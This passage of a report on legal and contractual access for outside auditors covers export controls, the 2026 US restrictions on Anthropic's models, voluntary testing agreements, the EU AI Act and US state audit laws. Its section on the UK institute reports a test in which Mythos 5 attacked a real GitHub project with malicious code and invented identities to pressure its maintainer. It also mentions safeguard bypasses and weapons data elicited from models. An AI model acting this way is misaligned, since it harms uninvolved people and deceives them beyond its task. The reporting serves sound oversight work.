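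eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* sets out a similar rule under the ITAR, but it limits recipients to the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data. This rules out the engineer in Brazil. It also creates a problem for a US citizen who opens a colleague's file in a Paris hotel, because they are outside the United States.

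### Remote use of software

An auditor who only sends inputs to a program on a US server and reads the results never receives the program. BIS considered this kind of remote service in three advisory opinions, which are answers to companies' questions.

In the earliest opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that a company renting out computing capacity is not exporting, because it ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The company need not ask about the customer's nationality, but it needs a licence if it knows that the service will directly assist certain weapons work. Unpublished manuals and technical advice on how to use the service are subject to the EAR. A 2011 opinion did not treat the work of cloud companies' foreign network administrators on customers' data as a deemed export by the provider.

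BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the situation closest to a black-box audit, in which customers abroad used software on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". DeButts (2014) read the three opinions together as showing how companies could offer such services abroad without needing export authorisation.

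The drone's maker could rely on this reasoning to let an engineer in Brazil test the route planner over the internet. It would need to consider separately any call in which its staff explained how the planner worked. The 2009 opinion also warns that different facts may lead to different obligations, so an auditor shouldn't assume that it covers access to a model's internals.

In black-box tests, an AI model can also produce controlled information that nobody gave it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four US developers. Each model, when asked plain questions with no attempt to defeat its safeguards, produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as ITAR technical data. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate.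 A foreign evaluator whose test for dangerous capabilities succeeds might therefore receive controlled information. The article argues that the developer would probably be the exporter, and that tricking the model would not automatically excuse the developer. For such a test, the developer can have a US person read the answers and give the foreign evaluator only the scores.

### The short life of the control on model weights

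For a time, the EAR also had an entry for AI model weights, 4E091. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created it in January 2025. According to a summary on Mondaq, which carries law firms' client notes, the entry covered the closed weights of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS said at the time that it believed no existing model met the criteria.

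Exporting covered weights to any country would have required a licence, although an exception would have covered many exports to companies from a group of favoured countries. A foreign auditor who wanted a copy of the weights for white-box tests would have had to qualify for the exception or get a licence. An auditor sending queries to the model would not have received the weights.

The requirement never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed 4E091 and a related provision that had extended US control to weights trained abroad on certain US-controlled chips.

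Removing the entry did not settle how export law treats AI models. In June 2026, while the three advisory opinions were still on BIS's website, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that treated remote access to a model as a release. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq in July, called this a break with the department's consistent past approach. The firm also cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked that power. The argument for covering remote access is that a remote user can benefit from a dangerous capability without possessing the model, so controlling only copies would miss much of the risk. This is a strong reason for Congress to change the law, but it does not show that existing law already covers remote access.

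### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The rule that removed 4E091 also introduced a control on remote computing. BIS (2026) says the control is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

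The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The total includes the restricted companies' access across the data centre and any others linked to it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also applies if a data centre changes its use of the chips after receiving them. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

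The rule affects audits mainly when a Chinese-owned auditor needs a lot of computing power. If such a firm ran white-box tests on eight H100 chips in a Singapore data centre, it would use about 1% of the limit, though the data centre would still have to add that to what its other restricted customers used. A British audit firm's use would not count towards the limit just because an employee was a Chinese citizen, since the rule depends on where the company has its headquarters.

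The rule does not treat letting someone query software as an export, and it does not control weights. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS's explanation extends the limit to computing power that a customer from elsewhere uses to train AI models for a D:5 company or to supply models to one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, and doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has not passed. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

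Export law can also require an outside check. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), certain AI chips can be exported to China only if a qualified third-party laboratory tests them.

### The EU and China

Complying with US law does not excuse an auditor from complying with other countries' laws, as BIS states in the EAR. An auditor working across borders may therefore need permission from two governments for the same document.

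The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 applies a common list of controlled items, and the member states issue most of the licences. Sending listed software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them online, is an export. A general authorisation allows exports of most listed items to a few countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, without an individual licence. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a German maker can usually show a controlled drawing to an Indian engineer who lives in Munich, although restrictions on technical assistance can apply if the work relates to weapons. If the drawing contains controlled US technology, US law may still treat showing it to the engineer as a release to India.

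The EU regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for encrypted data. It also does not specify how to treat a foreign user who runs software on a European server without receiving a copy, so the auditor should ask the national licensing authority. The EU's control list, as revised in 2025, has no entry specifically for AI model weights.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the US approach. It covers controlled items, including technical data, that a Chinese citizen or organisation provides to a foreign organisation or individual, so an export can occur without anything crossing a border. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export and restricted technologies that they may export only with a licence. In 2020 China added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted category. An exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval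 before substantive negotiations and a licence after signing the contract. If an audit would transfer such technology to a foreign auditor, the company may have to seek approval before negotiating terms with the auditor.

### Licence terms that forbid testing or disclosure

A supplier's contract can forbid what export law allows. Confidentiality clauses often limit documents to the buyer's own employees, which excludes an outside auditor. Other clauses ban reverse engineering or allow the buyer to use the software only for its internal business. Some vendors use DeWitt clauses, which let customers measure performance but not publish the results. They are named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests in the 1980s displeased the database company Oracle. Terms for commercial AI services commonly forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, which adversarial testing requires.

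Local law may override some contract terms. The EU's 2009 software directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, to work out the ideas behind it, and voids contract terms that forbid this. It does not entitle the user to the source code. US courts have been more willing to enforce contractual bans on reverse engineering.

To find the terms, the auditor starts from the list of parts and asks the maker for every agreement covering each closed part. For software, a bill of materials listing each library and its supplier helps to find parts that the maker's engineers have forgotten. The important clause may be outside the main contract, which often refers to online terms, a separate confidentiality agreement or a licence file that comes with the software. The auditor should read the version of each document in force at purchase and any later version that replaced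 it, looking for words such as "benchmark", "reverse engineer", "disclose" and "third party". The supplier may also have to follow its own suppliers' terms. If the navigation unit contains another company's signal-processing library, the supplier should confirm in writing that it can consent to the audit without that company's agreement.

Permission to test and permission to publish are separate, and the auditor needs both. Suppose the contract for the navigation unit allows testing but forbids publishing measurements without the supplier's consent. The auditor runs 300 trials, and the largest error is 2.4 metres. The supplier may let the auditor publish that every error was below 3 metres but not the exact figure, which is enough because the drone's safety calculation relies only on the 3-metre limit. But if the auditor asks for consent after the trials, the supplier can approve a good result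 and block a bad one. The auditor should get consent before the trials to publish whether the unit passed or failed.

### Who may see which part of the drone

The auditor can now fill in a table for the whole team. Suppose the drone's maker and the supplier are both in the United States and consent to the access shown. The route planner is EAR99. Exporting the navigation unit, its firmware or its technology to India or Brazil requires a licence under the EAR. None of the auditors is on a government restricted list.

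| Component | US citizen in the US | Indian citizen in the US on a work visa | Brazilian engineer in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Reads the published source code; no licence | Reads the published source code; no licence | Downloads the published source code; no licence |
| Route planner | Examines source code and weights under a confidentiality agreement; no licence | Examines source code and weights under a confidentiality agreement; no licence | Receives the same files or tests remotely; no licence |
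| Navigation unit, tested from outside | Tests it on a bench; no licence | Tests it on a bench, seeing only inputs and outputs; no licence | Tests a unit in the US over a remote link; probably no licence, but **unsettled** |
| Navigation unit, compiled firmware | Examines it; no licence | Receives a copy; no licence to receive it, but **unsettled** if they take it apart | Receives a copy; licence needed |
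| Navigation unit, source code and design documents | Reads them; no licence | Reads them; licence needed | Reads them, even on a remote screen; licence needed |

It is unsettled whether the Indian auditor may lawfully examine the compiled firmware. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, so the supplier can give the auditor a copy without making a deemed export. But security auditors routinely disassemble firmware, which may reveal controlled technology. The definition of release includes inspection that reveals technology, and BIS's text does not explain how that applies when the auditor extracts the technology from a lawfully received file.

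Whether the remote link needs a licence is uncertain for a different reason. The 2014 opinion concerned software on a server, whereas the engineer would be controlling hardware on a laboratory bench. A link that returns only positions probably reveals no technology, but the case for a licence is much stronger if it also returns the unit's internal signals.

If the drone used a frontier AI model instead of its small route planner, it would also be unclear whether both foreign auditors could lawfully access the model. The specific control on model weights no longer exists, but the Commerce Department has shown that it may impose a licence requirement on one company's models by letter, so the developer would need to check for such a letter before every audit.

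Establishing who may lawfully see the navigation unit would be even harder under the ITAR, which do not exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. BIS's advisory opinions would not help, because they apply only to the EAR.

When a case is uncertain, the supplier can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, but either may delay the audit. Dividing the work is often quicker. The US citizen could read the navigation unit's documents while the Indian auditor tests it on the bench and the Brazilian engineer examines the planner. The team would then need a technology control plan, a written procedure that universities and defence companies use to keep controlled material from staff who are not allowed to see it. The plan would cover who can open which files, how the team logs access, and what its members may discuss. The US citizen could tell the others that the documents support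 the 3-metre claim, but could not explain how the unit achieves it.

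## How the 2026 US controls on Anthropic's models affected outside testing

Who may lawfully see a closed component can change within a day. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the ban covered testers who had checked the models' safeguards shortly before. Mythos 5 can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, so Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 has the same underlying capabilities but more safety filters, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June.

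### The order and its reversal

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time with no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

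Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fortune counted over 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Anthropic restored access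 the next day.

The exemption went by employer, not by nationality. Its effect is easiest to see with three testers who all want to examine Mythos 5:

| Tester | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a US audit firm not on the list | No licence needed, but the model is off | No licence needed, but no access | No licence needed; access only if Anthropic grants it |
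| Indian citizen at a US company on the list | Licence needed; the model is off | Exempt; has access | No licence needed; has access |
| British government laboratory | Licence needed; the model is off | Licence needed; no access | No licence needed; access only if Anthropic grants it |

The American in the first row lost access because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. In the last days of June, a foreign engineer at a listed company could use the model, while a British laboratory with far more testing experience had no access to it.

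### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to control chip sales to particular customers in China, but never one so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign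 military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

Lawyers thought both provisions were a poor fit. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and that even the unenforced entry 4E091 covered only weights. Lutnick also did not name any item that people need Mythos or Fable to develop, produce or use, though the EAR's definition of technology requires one. The military-intelligence provision concerns listed countries, but he used it to require licences even for civilians in unlisted countries such as Canada.

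He also treated remote use of a model as a release of it, contrary to BIS's earlier advisory opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out how the department might defend this. Foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own model on the answers (distillation), so access could amount to a slow transfer. The essay responds that an engineer can also work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. That response helps a foreign tester in Texas, but a tester in London has to rely on the argument that no copy of the model crosses the border.

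On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies, and what his criteria were for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

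Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the government of exceeding its authority under the 2018 Act and other statutes. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge therefore never ruled on the legal grounds, and the next developer to receive such a letter will have no decision from this case to cite.

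### The security case and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. If the method unlocked Mythos's full abilities, anyone with a Fable account could have searched for undiscovered flaws in US networks. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis for the order but accepts that the public record gives the risk finding a factual basis. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body.

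Anthropic objected that the method was narrow. It consisted essentially of asking the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, new releases would essentially stop. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

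Both accounts could be true, since Fable could have had a narrow weakness but no universal one. The dispute was about how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall, and the government published neither its evaluation nor its threshold. The House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the names of any outside evaluators who helped prepare them. In an August letter, five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what legal authority (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). While Fable was off, researchers who relied on the public service could not repeat the disputed method themselves.

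### The UK institute after June

AISI had more at stake than any other foreign tester. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described it as the only non-American government body to receive the original Mythos model for safety testing. The British government has given it £360 million, while CAISI was due to get about $10 million this year. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the order applied to AISI as to any other foreign organisation.

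After the controls ended, AISI tested Mythos 5 again in July, asking it to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack did not succeed. Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis on 23 October.

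The test ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models, so it isn't evidence about the public version of Fable. It also exposed a stranger's project to an attack, which is a drawback of outside testing. But if the June order had stayed in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI run the test.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. AISI had not received it beforehand, the first time that had happened with a major model, according to *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times story. The Indian Express reported that AISI confirmed this the same month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The June order could not have been the reason, because Lutnick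 had named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and had since withdrawn the controls.

Washington may have influenced who got access to frontier models in other ways, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can volunteer to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before they give them to other partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the threshold for inclusion is classified. On 25 June, Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cited a single source who said the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI then started with a small group and said the government had requested it. In August, CNBC cited two people who said the government now decided which organisations got frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House calls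 participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Politico published the most direct report about AISI on 24 September. Its sources said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. Neither company had replied to a request for confirmation when Kelly (2026) covered the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

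There was no complete ban, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted on the record in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A rule that US testers go first would fit both that fact and the Politico report. AISI would then mainly lose time. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a late tester can still find problems but misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch.

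In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so his statement does not settle whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He said he was very confident testing would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

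### The EU, South Korea and the complaint of discrimination

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, and Bloomberg reported that the agency still did not have Mythos 5.1.

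The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘미토스 후폭풍’ 속 앤트로픽 임원 방한…한국, 프로젝트 참여 추진* reported that South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) were both seeking access in May, following AISI's example. On 3 June the science ministry announced that KISA had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The US order took effect nine days later, and KISA lost both a defensive tool and a chance to study the model.

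The controls unsettled national AI safety institutes, according to Kim Myuhng-joo, head of the Korean AI Safety Institute, in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Kim said delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier before it acted this way again. The same month, fears of losing access to foreign models sped up the Korean government's plans for its own cybersecurity model, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

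Allies complain that the US treated them as outsiders regardless of the risk they posed. Chatham House notes that every partner exempted on 26 June was American, and argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute suggested that Washington, which increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, might see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

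The complaint is more persuasive for testers than for customers in general. Lutnick said he feared that the models would reach hostile military intelligence. AISI had already tested both models, and a tester who uses a model remotely has no copy for anyone to steal. The government could have exempted such testers on 26 June without weakening its stated case. Miles Brundage, who has proposed deep access for outside auditors of frontier AI, called the later withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

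### Models that no outsider has seen

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* defends the June order but argues that it left out unreleased models. AI companies use their newest models internally for months before outsiders learn of them, and the institute estimates that these models were about two months ahead of public ones as of early 2026. Lutnick's letter did not cover successors to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so a foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could still have used a more capable unreleased model. The institute cites reports that a successor finished training in late June.

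The institute wants companies to disclose to US agencies any model that matches or exceeds their best, whatever its stage of development. Its options range from regular reports to required access for the agencies. Its reading of the letter is right, and the gap is a weakness in a control meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign intelligence services. But all its options serve only the US government. Independent auditors, American or foreign, could still test only the models that developers chose to share.

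## Securing access through contracts, voluntary agreements and law

An auditor who may lawfully examine a closed component still needs its owner to grant access. Deep access to AI models usually depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

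### What an access agreement settles

The drone's auditor might agree these terms with the maker for the route planner:

| Question | Agreed term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | The planner in software version 3.1, identified by its digest | The maker supplies a special build for the audit |
| How deep is the access? | Source code and weights on the maker's computers, plus simulated flights | The auditor sees a failure but cannot trace its cause |
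| How much time? | 15 working days, counted from when the simulator works | Setup uses up the time |
| What computing resources? | Two simulators, eight hours a day | The auditor runs too few trials |
| What stays confidential? | Code and weights, but the auditor may warn the aviation regulator of a danger to life | The auditor finds a hazard and can't tell anyone |
| What may the auditor publish? | The conclusion and the number of trials, whatever the result | The maker buries a failure |
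| Who checks redactions? | A lawyer whom both sides chose reads the full report and decides | The maker labels an awkward finding a trade secret |
| What if the maker refuses a request? | Five working days' silence counts as refusal, and the auditor reports it | The maker delays until the time runs out |

The time and computing an auditor gets can matter as much as the depth of its access. If a simulated flight takes 20 minutes, two simulators running eight hours a day complete 48 flights, so the 300 flights needed to support the planner's failure rate of 1 in 100 take just over six days. If the maker offers one simulator for five days, the auditor gets only 120 flights, which support a rate of only about 1 in 40 even if none fails. Combined with the monitor's 1 in 100, that gives 1 intrusion in 4,000 flights, so the auditor could not confirm the claim of 1 in 10,000 despite having read all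 the planner's code.

The maker should see the draft report, because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Whoever checks the redactions must be allowed to read the redacted text, so a report on the navigation unit needs a lawyer who can lawfully receive the controlled technology. If the unit's supplier will not sign, the agreement should list the unit as unavailable from the start.

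### Voluntary agreements with developers and governments

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), AI developers find outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous capability threshold or when they are introducing a new kind of safeguard. The Forum identifies three uses. Assessors may confirm the developer's results, for example by repeating its tests. They may apply different methods to see whether the conclusions still hold, which usually requires more hands-on access and sometimes a version of the model with limited safety training. Or they may supply expertise the developer lacks, which helps the developer but doesn't check its claims.

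The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information necessary, with weights and training data protected. This is reasonable security practice, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides what is necessary. The Forum also acknowledges that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which assessors often struggle to get. If the agreement omits these items, the assessor may be unable to explain why their result differs from the developer's.

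Governments negotiate similar access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release, and the UK institute has relied on such cooperation since. No British statute gives it a right of access to models, so it had no legal remedy when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the body now called CAISI in August 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers cover testing before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

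The voluntary 30-day review under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a second American channel. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The terms of access cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use. The order's section on the review may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or pre-approval of new models.

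Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models, limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. These terms protect the developer's secrets, but nothing reported so far gives an independent auditor access or obliges the government to publish its findings.

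On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord that describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it names no auditors, sets no technical standards for their tests and is not legally binding. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and that nobody can show they have broken a promise of that kind.

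### Compulsory access under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives public authorities rights that private auditors do not have. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 74 entitles national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the tests and checks it could make from the data and documentation, or found them insufficient, so it cannot begin an investigation by demanding code. Article 74 probably would not apply to the example drone, because the Act largely leaves unmanned aircraft to EU aviation law.

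Article 78 requires the authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets confidential, expressly including source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties weaken a provider's argument that disclosure to an authority would expose its secrets to rivals.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission has two powers:

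- **Information.** Under Article 91 it can request the documentation that providers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 its AI Office can test a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

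A provider that refuses either kind of request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not mention model weights. Its phrase about technical means seems broad enough to cover white-box tests on the provider's own machines, but a provider could dispute that. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluation but consider it currently unfeasible. For remote access, they recommend combining technical safeguards with confidentiality agreements because state-backed attackers may try to steal the model.

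The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties and the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Authorities can use Article 74 to get source code only once the high-risk requirements take effect, because until then they have no requirement to check the code against and cannot show that they need it. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of these requirements, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delays to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

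It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 91 or 92. Neither article requires it to announce a request, and both allow an informal "structured dialogue" beforehand, so a provider may hand over what the Commission wants before any formal demand. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in June as a result of negotiation, two months before these powers took effect.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment. The second exception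 is generous because the provider judges who is qualified.

The code also covers several of the questions in the drone's agreement. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and calls for adequate computing resources and access to the model. After release, signatories give selected outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 working days.

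### Audit and disclosure in US state law

No US state law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier AI developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this.

| Law | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure of safety frameworks; reports of serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, including how far outside evaluators took part |
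| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, and a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; phasing in | Standards for auditors, but no duty to be audited |

New York was nearly the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its original act required them to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in the 2026 amendments, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Some narrower laws require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) mentions South Carolina's code for online services used by children. A California law signed in September, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according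 to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The Illinois governor signed the state's act on 7 July 2026, and its audit duty begins in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The engrossed bill, a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, shows how a legislature can write an access agreement into law. Under that version, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require review on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

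The bill is weaker on redactions. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. But the state agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report, and the bill doesn't assign anyone to compare it with the original. The audit also covers whether the developer complied with the act, including its own published framework, so a developer that set itself undemanding safety thresholds could pass.

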